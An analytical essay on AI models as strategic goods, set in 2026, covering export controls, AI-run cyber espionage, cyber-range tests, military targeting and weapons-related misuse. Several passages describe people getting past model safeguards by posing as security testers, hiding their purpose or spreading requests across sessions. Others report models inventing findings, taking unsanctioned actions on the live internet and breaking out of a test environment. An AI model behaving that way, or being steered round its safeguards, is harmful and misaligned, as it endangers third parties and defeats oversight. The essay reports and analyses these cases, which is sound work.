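# Why AI Is a Strategic Good: One Model as Weapon, Weapons Tool and Target for Theft

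## What makes a good strategic, and what an AI model is

A strategic good is an asset that needs attention from the top of government because a state competing with other states cannot safely leave it to markets or to any one of its own agencies. Oil has been one for most of the past century, and uranium and aircraft engines have been at various times. Advanced artificial intelligence is now a strategic good too, and governments treat it as one. Its central product is the model, a trained AI system such as Claude, GPT or Kimi, which answers questions, writes programs and carries out long tasks on a computer.

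Two episodes from 2026 show governments treating AI models as strategic goods. On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, not to give foreign nationals access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without an export licence. The order covered foreigners anywhere in the world and cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, according to The Straits Times's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic switched both models off the same night. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. In October China's Ministry of Commerce proposed adding leading AI models to its catalogue of controlled technologies. Recent entries had mostly concerned rare earths, magnets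 and battery materials, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

### Why military usefulness is a poor test

AI is useful to armies, which is the obvious reason to call it a strategic good, but so many goods are useful to armies that this test is hard to limit. American officials faced the same problem early in the Cold War, when the United States and its allies were withholding strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. The Foreign Operations Administration's 1954 report to Congress, *East-West Trade Trends*, counted as strategic whatever would make "a significant contribution to the warmaking power of the Soviet bloc". Officials recognized that even bicycles and typewriters strengthen an economy, and that a stronger economy can support a stronger army. During the Korean War, the US Commerce Department had in effect concluded that every good was strategic,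 and had argued for a complete embargo. The 1954 report rejected that position because the West profited from the trade too. Some cases were easy, such as separating a jet plane from a suit of clothing, or cobalt from butter. For the goods in between, the allied governments compared their facts and tried to agree.

Beyond its definition, the report adds that the same item could matter more or less depending on where it was going and how well supplied the countries behind the Iron Curtain were. An item's importance therefore depended on scarcity as well as usefulness.

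The political scientist David Baldwin complained that people kept using "strategic" as if it meant "militarily useful", and *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2020) starts from his complaint. Machine guns, for example, are militarily useful but not strategic. Every army needs them, but many firms in many countries make them, so a defence ministry can buy as many as it needs and no head of government has to worry about the supply.

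### Ding and Dafoe's formula

In place of usefulness they propose a product of three factors:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's military or economic value. An externality is a harm or benefit to someone other than the decision-maker, so the second factor measures how badly firms, or single agencies such as an air force, will look after the asset if each considers only its own interests. Nationalization here means how far those side effects stay with one nation and its allies, to a rival's disadvantage, instead of spreading across the world, and does not refer to state ownership. A published medical discovery may be important and bring its discoverer almost none of the benefit, but it scores low on nationalization because patients in rival countries benefit too.

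The formula has no units and nobody can calculate with it, but it matters that the factors are multiplied, because a zero on any one of them makes the result zero. If they were added, enormous importance could make up for the lack of any externality. Machine guns score close to zero on the second factor.

More surprisingly, even nuclear weapons can fail to count as strategic under this definition. Ding and Dafoe point out in a footnote that a state which owns such weapons already manages them with great care, so there may be little neglect left to correct. This makes more sense if "strategic" describes where another hour of a president's attention would do the most good, rather than how important an asset is. The drawback is that an asset's score depends on how well the government is already doing its job, so the asset can stop being strategic without having changed.

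The June order illustrates an externality in AI. Anthropic believed that officials had acted in response to a "jailbreak", a way round the safeguards that kept Fable 5 from carrying out cybersecurity tasks. The company earns the revenue from a release, while the victims of any attack bear most of the harm, so company and state may judge the same flaw differently. Anthropic called the order disproportionate and, as The Straits Times reported, argued that applying the same standard across the industry would halt essentially all new releases. The company may have been right, because an externality gives the state a reason to review a decision but does not guarantee that the state will decide better.

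### Three ways in which markets fall short

Firms that lead in making some assets tend to stay ahead, and newcomers can hardly get in. An aircraft engine, for example, takes years of work and large sums to develop before anyone buys one, and each design draws on what its maker learned from the last. Ding and Dafoe call this the cumulative logic, and one of their cases is the Avon, a British jet engine of the 1950s. A firm with such a lead may license its designs abroad for a good price. Its shareholders benefit, but its country may lose an advantage that it cannot buy back.

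Railroads show why private investors may build too little infrastructure. A railroad company collected fares and freight charges, but not the gains to farmers who could now sell to distant cities, to steelworks that grew up along the line, or to an army that could mobilise in days. Investors who compare only their own costs and receipts will therefore build less track than is best for the nation.

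The third logic is dependency. Before 1914, for example, Germany imported nitrates from Chile for both fertiliser and explosives. The buyers had good reason to choose a cheap and reliable supplier, but no incentive to plan for a naval war. Then the British blockade cut off the supply. Germany could go on fighting largely because its chemists had recently learned to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and its factories could turn the ammonia into nitrates.

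An asset can fall under more than one logic, and Ding and Dafoe place both oil and computer chips under all three. Chips qualify because chip factories are very expensive and improve with experience, nearly every other industry uses chips, and a government can cut off foreign buyers. AI also fits the infrastructure logic, because most industries can use it. Ding has since argued that how widely AI spreads through an economy matters more than who has the best model.

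The formula leaves out time. In *Critical Conditions*, a guide for allied governments on economic dependence, Bromley, Freymann and Suzuki (2026) ask how quickly the victim of a cut-off could adapt. When China restricted exports of rare earths to Japan in 2010, Japanese firms and agencies built other supply chains within several years, so China lost some of its leverage by using it. The German chemists are another example of such adaptation. An asset may be highly strategic for three years and barely so after ten, which matters a good deal for AI because its leaders measure their advantage in months.

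Bromley and colleagues also give a reason to distrust the label. Companies that want subsidies exaggerate how critical their products are, foreign suppliers that want to keep their customers understate it, and allied governments still have no shared method for telling who is right. Officials and think tanks now call everything from AI to marine batteries critical. On this view, a high rating should be justified for each technology, including AI.

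### What an AI model is

Whether AI is a strategic good may depend on which part of AI is meant. "AI" can refer to a warehouse full of chips, a file, a service on a website or the knowledge in a few thousand people's heads, and these have very different economics.

A model begins as an enormous set of random numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, the developer's computers give it a stretch of text, have it guess what comes next, and adjust the numbers very slightly to bring the guess closer to the actual text. They repeat this over trillions of words. In later rounds they set the model tasks, such as programming problems, and reinforce whatever led to a good result. Engineers don't program the resulting abilities by hand. The result of training is a file of numbers, and anyone who has that file and enough chips can run the model.

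Running an AI model means loading its weights into chips' memory and passing a user's text through the weights. The model produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

Both steps use compute, the field's word for computing power, but in very different amounts. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token of text, and running takes about two. ("Active" because many models use only a fraction of their parameters on any given token.) Suppose that a model has 100 billion active parameters and that its developer trains it on 30 trillion tokens:

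6 × 10¹¹ × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This is close to the largest Chinese training runs as of October 2026, which ChinaTalk, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish the model's training run in a little over seven weeks. A 1,000-token answer from the same model takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, which one of those chips can do in about half a second. The training run therefore takes as many operations as some 90 billion such answers.

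An AI model is stored as a file. China's Ministry of Commerce proposes to control any model with at least two trillion parameters, among other criteria, and ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models that have reached that size. At one byte per parameter, such a model takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. A copy costs about as much as the drive and works exactly as well as the original. The owner still has the original and may not notice the copying. Eight chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each can hold and run the model, though serving millions of customers takes vastly more.

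### What is scarce and what is not

The chips are the physical part. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares compute with oil and steel as a resource that is scarce, concentrated, controllable, and valuable to both economies and armies. Developers need it to train models, run experiments, and serve users. OpenAI, the maker of GPT, was spending nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. Chips also have a physical location, so a government can inspect the building that houses them or stop a shipment on its way there. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand, according to a White House statement that the policy researcher Ryan Fedasiuk cites in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*.

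The standard objection is that clever methods can replace compute. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the performance of GPT-4, a model from 2023, at roughly a tenth of the training cost. IAPS replies that developers who find a more efficient method use the savings to train a bigger model. This is convincing for the frontier, the most capable models at any given time, where everyone wants more chips than they can get. It is much less convincing for a fixed level of ability, because falling costs will bring that level within reach of more and more people, whatever happens at the frontier. That matters to a state worried about what a model of that ability can do in the wrong hands.

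Know-how is easier to move than the chips but harder to move than the file. It includes the training data, the code that prepares the data, and the many tricks that experienced staff know. It can spread when staff change employers or code leaks.

How widely a model's weights spread depends first on whether its developer publishes them. Anthropic and OpenAI keep their leading models closed, which means they keep the weights and sell only access. A customer types a question, the company's own computers run the model, and the answer comes back. Most of China's leading developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download and run. The training data and training code usually remain secret, so a downloader can use and alter the model but cannot repeat its training. Anthropic could obey the June order within hours because it held the only copies of the weights and could shut off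 access to them. A developer that has published its weights cannot do this, so Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, looks for other points at which a government could intervene.

Governments disagree on which part to guard. China's proposal covers weights and the private know-how behind them. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department instead dropped a general control on the weights of the most advanced models and tightened its rules on chips and on computing power that foreigners rent remotely, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

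The formula helps explain why weights are an awkward case. Like an engine design, they give their owner a cumulative advantage, since a rival would need the chips, the people and months of training to make its own. Yet a thief could carry the whole advantage away on a hard drive. A company that guards its weights poorly risks its own profits, but its country risks much more, and this is the kind of gap between private and national interest that makes an asset strategic. If the company publishes the weights, allies and rivals both benefit and the nationalization factor falls, although the model is unchanged. *Digital oil* (Russell and McGravey, 2025) argues that oil is a better analogy for AI and chips than nuclear technology is. The analogy works well for chips but fails for weights, because weights can be copied and oil can't.

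### The claim to be tested

The argument for treating an AI model as a new kind of strategic good is that it fills three roles at once, while earlier technologies filled only some of them. An attacker can use it as a weapon to break into computer systems. A weapons programme can use it as a weapons tool, to help design or produce other arms such as biological weapons. It is also a target for theft, because it costs so much to make and so little to copy. A thief can train another model on its outputs, which is called distillation, or copy the weights and, on this argument, get the weapon and the weapons tool together.

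Each part of the claim could be wrong or exaggerated. Skilled operators may account for most of what AI-assisted attacks achieve. Weapons programmes may stall because they lack materials and people with hands-on experience, which no model supplies. A stolen model file may be of little use to a thief who lacks the chips to run it, or may be out of date within months. Even if one model is a weapon, a tool for making weapons and a target for theft, it still has to be shown that this combination changes anything for the states that have to deal with it.

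## The model used as a weapon

A stored model does no harm, but it becomes a weapon, if that is the right word, when somebody gives it a target, software tools that can reach the target, and compute. It can then carry out most of an operation by itself, working for hours. It examines the victim's network, tries something, reads the result and decides what to try next. A model that uses tools to pursue a goal this way is called an agent.

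A person still has to pick the target, but that is also true of a missile, so it hardly disqualifies the model as a weapon. How the model and its operators divide the work matters more.

### The campaign disclosed in November 2025

In the best-documented case, Anthropic found in mid-September 2025 that hackers were using Claude Code, its agent for programmers, to try to break into roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, and described the operation in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

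Human operators chose the targets and built the framework that ran many copies of Claude. They got past Claude's training against harmful work by posing as employees of legitimate security firms. Claude then surveyed the networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value, and kept notes that would let another team take over. The operators approved the move from surveying networks to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of what to take. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

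Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. This figure measures labour, so it can understate the importance of the people directing the operation. It also does not measure uplift, which is how much more an actor can do with AI than without it. Anthropic could not determine how many of the intrusions the group would have managed without Claude, because it sees only what happens on its own service.

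Claude gave the group extra labor rather than a new kind of attack. The group's tools were mostly open-source programs that security testers use every day. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check its claims, which used up some of the time they had saved. It is hard to say whether a handful of successes against 30 targets is a poor result, because nobody knows how a human crew would have done against the same targets.

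Some retellings exaggerated the attack's speed. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning*, the agents executed thousands of actions a second. Anthropic reported thousands of requests at the peak and a rate of several a second, which is still faster than any person could type them.

### A Russian operation

A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described a more successful user of its models, GTG-20006. The group has at least one Russian-speaking operator, and Anthropic's evidence fits public reporting that connects it to Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments say is part of Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic counted more than 20 target organisations, most of them in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, across the group's planning, reconnaissance and live operations.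 The group took mail from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. It also stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built.

The group also used AI to recover from detection with less human work. Spies who break into computers have traditionally used a set of tools until security companies learned to recognise it, and then skilled people had to spend time building another. GTG-20006 had AI agents watch for detections and rework the tools until security products no longer recognised them, while the human operator mostly refined the agents' instructions. Anthropic concludes that the burden has shifted to the defender, "at least in theory".

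None of the break-ins that Anthropic reported involved its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which are cheaper or older, so an attacker may not need a frontier model. It is also possible that stricter safeguards on Fable and Mythos kept attackers from using them, or that Anthropic failed to catch those who did.

### What simulated attacks add

Real cases have no comparison group, so governments also test models on simulated company networks, which they call cyber ranges. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises figures that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of Britain's signals intelligence agency that advises on defence, published in March 2026. Eighteen months earlier, the best public models had made almost no progress on a realistic simulated attack. By early 2026 the best one completed more than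 half of it, nearly six times as many steps as its predecessor, and a full attempt cost about £65. No public model finished the attack, and the NCSC added that the models were noisy and so fairly easy to detect.

These figures were out of date within weeks. In April the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that an Anthropic model had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated network in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take human experts 20 hours. AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of the same model succeeded in six of ten attempts. But the network was small and weakly defended, nobody was monitoring it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

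AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI reported on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that these two OpenAI models had taken control of the network in every completed run, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, a million dollars would pay for nearly 6,000 runs, and no state has enough expert hackers to work on that many networks at once.

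The models would break into real targets less often. In the test, AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody responded to the intrusion, and the models began with a connection to the network. An error in the router's settings also let them reach protected services more directly than AISI had intended, though real networks are also full of errors that their builders don't know about. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own.

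Tests on real software and hardware suggest the limits of the model's abilities in the autumn. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 39 per cent of the company's hard challenges, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

### Finding people

Armies and intelligence agencies also need to know who their targets are and where to find them. Anthropic argues in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) that much of what protects people is the long time analysts take to put together clues that are online or for sale.

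To test whether models can do this work, Anthropic gave them 6,000 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, hid the location data, and asked where each was taken. The models had no search engine or other tools. The best, Claude Mythos Preview, had a median error of 37 km, so half its guesses were closer than that. Anthropic compared this with the top 0.01 per cent of players of GeoGuessr, an online game in which people guess locations from street-level images, whose median error was 151 km.

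The two tasks are similar but not identical. The players could turn and move around within a scene, which should have helped them, while each model saw one still picture. But people post famous places on Flickr, which should have helped the models, while the game may drop a player on any road. A fair comparison would have people and models guess the same photographs. For military use, 37 km is accurate enough to locate a region but not a house. However, the model placed nearly a quarter of the photographs within one kilometre, and anyone who posts often gives an agency many chances to locate them that closely.

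Account linking means working out which accounts on different platforms belong to the same person. For this test Anthropic had a model write the social media posts of people in two fictional protest movements, in Mexico City and Kolkata, and made 200 tasks out of them at three levels of difficulty. It scored the models by

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of a model's links that were correct and R is the share of the true links that it found. A model that links everybody to everybody gets a high R and a poor score. Mythos Preview did best. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 roughly matched the leaders on the easy and medium tasks and fell behind when people had covered their tracks better. A typical task held 37,000 words, which an analyst would need about two and a half hours just to read, and Mythos Preview delivered its assessment in about 11 minutes. The posts were repetitive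 and artificial, however, so Anthropic treats the scores as a comparison between models and not as a forecast of how they would do with real people.

One test had models estimate where 1,697 real Twitter users lived from a week of each user's old posts. Mythos Preview's median error was 20 km, compared with 31 km for Sonnet 5, a weaker model. The models hadn't simply memorised the data. Given only the pseudonyms of a separate group of users, they did no better than always guessing New York. For 8 per cent of the users, at least one of six models guessed within a kilometre of home, and most of those users had named a street, a dormitory or a similar landmark. None of these tests involved tracking a moving person on a battlefield, which Anthropic leaves to later research.

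Governments are also using AI to save labour. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* reports that in China, a single religious affairs intelligence office has replaced many teams of analysts and uses an AI assistant for thousands of investigations a month. Jacob Klein, who heads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told Axios that AI was making this surveillance cheaper rather than changing whom governments target. Cheaper surveillance can still reach people whom nobody previously had time to watch.

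### Frontier models at war

The United States used a frontier model, Anthropic's Claude, in its 2026 war with Iran. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours after the United States and Israel began bombing on 28 February. They used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software with Claude built in that combines satellite images, surveillance feeds and other intelligence. Before the attack, Maven and Claude had proposed hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report. They also assessed the results of strikes. The Guardian reported that Maven recommended weapons as well and evaluated the legal grounds for a strike, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*.

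The Post relied on a few unnamed people, and Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment. Its account doesn't separate Claude's work from the rest of Maven's, and nobody outside the military can say how many targets planners would have found without Claude or Maven. The military's continued use of Anthropic's technology after a presidential ban is more telling. President Trump barred government agencies from using it hours before the first strikes, after a dispute over mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but gave them six months to remove it.

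A senior Pentagon official asserted that American forces had used another frontier model, Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in strikes on Iran, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026). CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reports, based on Anthropic's disclosures, that an Iran-linked user tried to use Claude to target American naval forces.

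A month into the Iran war, 13,000 targets had been struck. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that nearly nine months in, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the targeting systems were meant to generate as many valuable targets as possible. He said leaders had confused this with the separate question of whether striking more targets would win the war.

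### Weapon or enabler?

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that AI is an enabler, like the combustion engine or electricity, rather than a weapon. Unlike a missile, which has one purpose, the engine changed war through its use in trucks, tanks and aircraft. If AI is similar, counting models like warheads makes little sense, and the advantage goes to the armed forces that reorganise themselves to use it well. In May 1940, for example, France had more tanks than Germany but lost in six weeks. Horowitz also expected AI to spread quickly where commercial firms led its development, which would make an early lead hard to keep.

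Models now act without a person directing each step. In 2025, Claude worked for hours between approvals, and models have since become far better at this. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal. OODA Loop reported that in September 2026 Astra became the first model to receive this rating.

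Some people point instead to models that went beyond their orders. AISI ran one security exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Much of the press said the models had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski object that the models were pursuing their assigned objective, and that people had reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. The objection is fair as far as responsibility goes. But an army wants weapons that hit what it aims at, so such incidents are a poor argument for calling a model a weapon in any case.

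Horowitz's comparison still works for the war in Iran, where bombs and missiles did the damage and the model helped choose their targets. It works badly for computer break-ins, where the model finds the flaw, then writes and runs the code that exploits it, so there is no separate weapon for it to enable. If anything, "weapon" understates the change, because GTG-1002 already had weapons in the form of open-source tools, and Claude replaced the people who would have used them. A state with enough chips can have a thousand copies of a model running within a day, while it would need more than a month to train a thousand skilled hackers.

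### Why the same skill also defends

A program that can find flaws in software is as useful to an attacker as to the software's owner. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested such programs in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that ended in August 2025. The finalists' systems searched large bodies of code without human help, found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted, and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws. Google's agent Big Sleep does similar work on widely used programs. In 2025 it helped to uncover a flaw in the database software SQLite that, according to Google, attackers already knew about and were about to use.

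The costs are low here too. AISI used frontier models to test one of its own computing systems. For less than £150 worth of tokens, one model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other users' data. The engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

Attackers and defenders need the same skill to find a flaw. Once it is found, the attacker has to exploit it somewhere, while the defender has to fix it and get the fix installed everywhere. This favours the attacker in the short run. In the longer run, a fixed flaw is gone for every attacker, and a software maker can search its code before release, when no attacker has seen it. According to the security firm NCC Group, defenders also benefit because they can use the most capable models openly, while attackers have to hide, and because defenders share what they learn, which gives models more defensive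 material to train on.

The model alone does not determine whether attackers or defenders gain more. Rebecca Slayton, who studies the history of technology and security, made the general point in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017). She defines the balance as the value of attack and defence to particular adversaries, minus their costs, which depend mostly on how skilfully each organisation manages complicated technology. Her main case was Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Slayton estimated that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran to defend itself, although most people took it as proof that attack had become cheap.

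If scarce skill made attacks like Stuxnet expensive, as she argues, a model that supplies the skill makes them cheaper. The model also supplies defenders with skill, but many of them lack a list of their own machines, permission to take a system offline, or somebody whose job is to install repairs. In October 2025, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technology chief, expected AI to reveal more weaknesses than organisations had the capacity to sort and fix, according to The Independent's *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'*. He expected a painful period for organisations that could not use AI for defence, though he thought the country would end up better off.

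In November 2026, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, saw a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. His reason was that attackers could now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses at enormous scale, not that AI had invented new ways to attack. The NCSC now tells organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. A bank with a large security team may manage that, but no model will make it possible for a hospital that has to keep an old scanner running on software its maker no longer updates.

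## The model used to develop weapons

A model needs only software and chips to break into a computer network. To make a missile or a biological virus, people have to turn the model's text and code into a physical object, which takes materials, machines and practical skill. How much the model helps depends on which of these was limiting the weapons programme.

### A method of inventing

In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches called hybrid corn the invention of a method of inventing. Seed companies could repeat the same breeding procedure to produce corn suited to each region's soil and weather. In 2018 the economists Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern applied the idea to AI, because programs that learn from data may change how people do research in many fields at once.

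A model that does good research may be worth more to a state than any single weapon, because the state can use it to work on missiles one month and on finding submarines the next, or to build better models. Buying a missile gives a state only that missile, and perhaps a copy once its engineers have spent years taking it apart.

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out that companies train general-purpose models in mathematics, programming and science because customers pay for those abilities. Much of what a weapons designer needs comes with them, so nobody has to pay for it separately. A firm that wanted to develop specialised software for designing weapons would first have to find buyers for it.

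All this assumes that ideas are in short supply. Many weapons programmes know quite well what they want to build and can't build it.

### Where the work gets stuck

Turning an idea into a usable weapon takes knowledge, design, software, testing, materials and manufacture. Speeding up one or two of these speeds up the whole programme by a smaller factor. Suppose a ten-year programme spends four years on design and software, then six on everything else. If a model makes design and software ten times as fast, the programme still takes 6.4 years.

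Much of the knowledge needed to develop weapons has been public for a long time. In the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists who had never worked on nuclear weapons to design one from published sources, and they produced a credible design. A model makes published material much quicker to find and understand, so acquiring this knowledge is now a low barrier for anyone who can get past the model's safeguards. Tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire through practice and rarely write down, is a higher barrier. A model can suggest why an experiment failed, which a textbook can't, but it has to rely on what the experimenter noticed.

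Models help most with design and software, because the product of that work is a file. They also help with testing, but a simulation contains only the physics that somebody put into it, so anyone building a rocket eventually has to test it by firing it.

Obtaining materials and manufacturing weapons still depend on factories, machine tools and willing suppliers, and a model mostly helps with the paperwork. In a case Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find middlemen in China and Hong Kong and to write enquiries that hid the final customer. The goods sought included German magnetometers and several thousand solar wafers of the kind used in space. Such help may well get goods past export controls.

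### Drones and rockets

Guided weapons depend heavily on software, so they are a good place to look for a large effect from AI. Anthropic had five models write code to steer a small simulated drone into a vehicle over the last few hundred metres. After each launch, the model received the flight record and camera images, changed its code and flew again. The nine settings ranged from a parked car in an empty field to a camouflaged or evading one. Each model had five trials of 12 launches in every setting, or 540 launches per model.

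| Model | Parked car, easy to see | Car at road speed | All nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

The averages combine easy and hard targets. About 48 of Opus 5's roughly 108 hits were on the parked car that stood out from its surroundings. When the car's colour blended in with the road, Opus 5 hit it 8 per cent of the time and the other models never did. No model could reliably hit a car that was camouflaged, took evasive action or drove among decoys.

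Opus 5 beat the Mythos models partly through better working habits. It made small changes to its code, while Mythos Preview kept rewriting large parts. It was also the only model to write a simple simulation of the drone, where it could test its code before using up a launch.

Kimi K3 did very poorly in this test but much better at dropping a payload from above. Against a stationary target, 83 per cent of its flights came within five metres, roughly the lethal radius of a grenade. Against a slow-moving target, 53 per cent did, compared with 76 per cent for Opus 5. In a navigation test, however, Kimi K3 kept relying on the satellite signal after Anthropic had jammed or faked it, and its drones ended up more than 100 metres from their destination. The gap between the best open-weight models and the closed ones therefore depends a lot on the task.

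Anthropic regards these results as a minimum, since the models had no internet access and no human partner to catch their mistakes. That seems right for the software, but a real drone might do worse because the simulated camera images were much simpler than those from a battlefield. Anthropic accepts that nothing replaces tests on hardware.

Anthropic's September 2026 disclosures include people who did have hardware. The company described six cases of conventional weapons work, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni group was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. The group used copies of Claude in place of software engineers. One wrote code, another did research and a third reviewed the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but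 others got through because the group hid its purpose and spread the work over many sessions.

The group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic found no evidence that the group had fielded a working weapon. But the group had already built a set of simulation tools that run offline, so it could still use them after Anthropic banned its accounts.

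A small team of freelancers in Russia used Claude to build software for a swarm of attack drones. They designed it to let a small onboard model choose targets, including people, and order the detonation without a human decision. They loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. They claimed to have funding from the defence ministry and other state bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this. A Chinese researcher with apparent links to the military built about 16 software modules for jamming radar and suppressing air defences, and partway through changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

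Anthropic is the only source for these cases and, as with the break-ins, did not establish how far the users would have got without Claude. The people building weapons already had expertise and access to hardware, and Claude saved them the cost of hiring programmers. Anthropic does not describe Claude inventing a new kind of weapon in any of the six cases. The cases are evidence that Claude made engineering cheaper, which is valuable to a poor or blockaded group but falls short of what Griliches meant.

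### Biology

Scientists may study how a virus could become more dangerous in order to prepare a vaccine or a weapon, and the experiments can be identical. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the weapons but allows research for protective purposes, so a government can describe much worrying work as defence, often truthfully. Even the researchers may not know the purpose of their work. Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, employed thousands of scientists, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

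Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. It did not name their countries or claim that any of them meant harm. In May 2026 its filters blocked a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Their requests came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists and disguised where its traffic came from. The platform's developers set it up to use a competitor's model for questions that Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned their accounts, they were back within days.

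Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters confined this work to its weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited and mostly clerical help with analysing data and planning studies. This is good evidence that the filters worked, but it shows little about how much a stronger model would have helped. Anthropic's tests found that its 2025 models fell well below the level needed to help an expert do dangerous research, but the company can no longer give that assurance about its current models.

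In the third case, a stronger model, Opus 5, took about an hour to draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, including the central hypothesis and the statistical plan. The filters let it through because the applicant wanted to learn how to weaken a virus by removing a gene that helps it escape the immune system. The same knowledge would be just as useful to someone who wanted to strengthen a virus.

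The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, from which chemists can make both painkillers and poisons. Anthropic's filters mostly allowed this work by design, because they are meant to stop novices from making known weapons. One of the researchers told Claude to describe a toxin and some viral proteins only vaguely in progress reports to a national programme. That might be a sign of a weapons project, or of a scientist guarding unpublished results.

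Anthropic concludes that no filter can reliably tell what an expert intends, and that it can safely offer its strongest biological abilities only to users it has vetted. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

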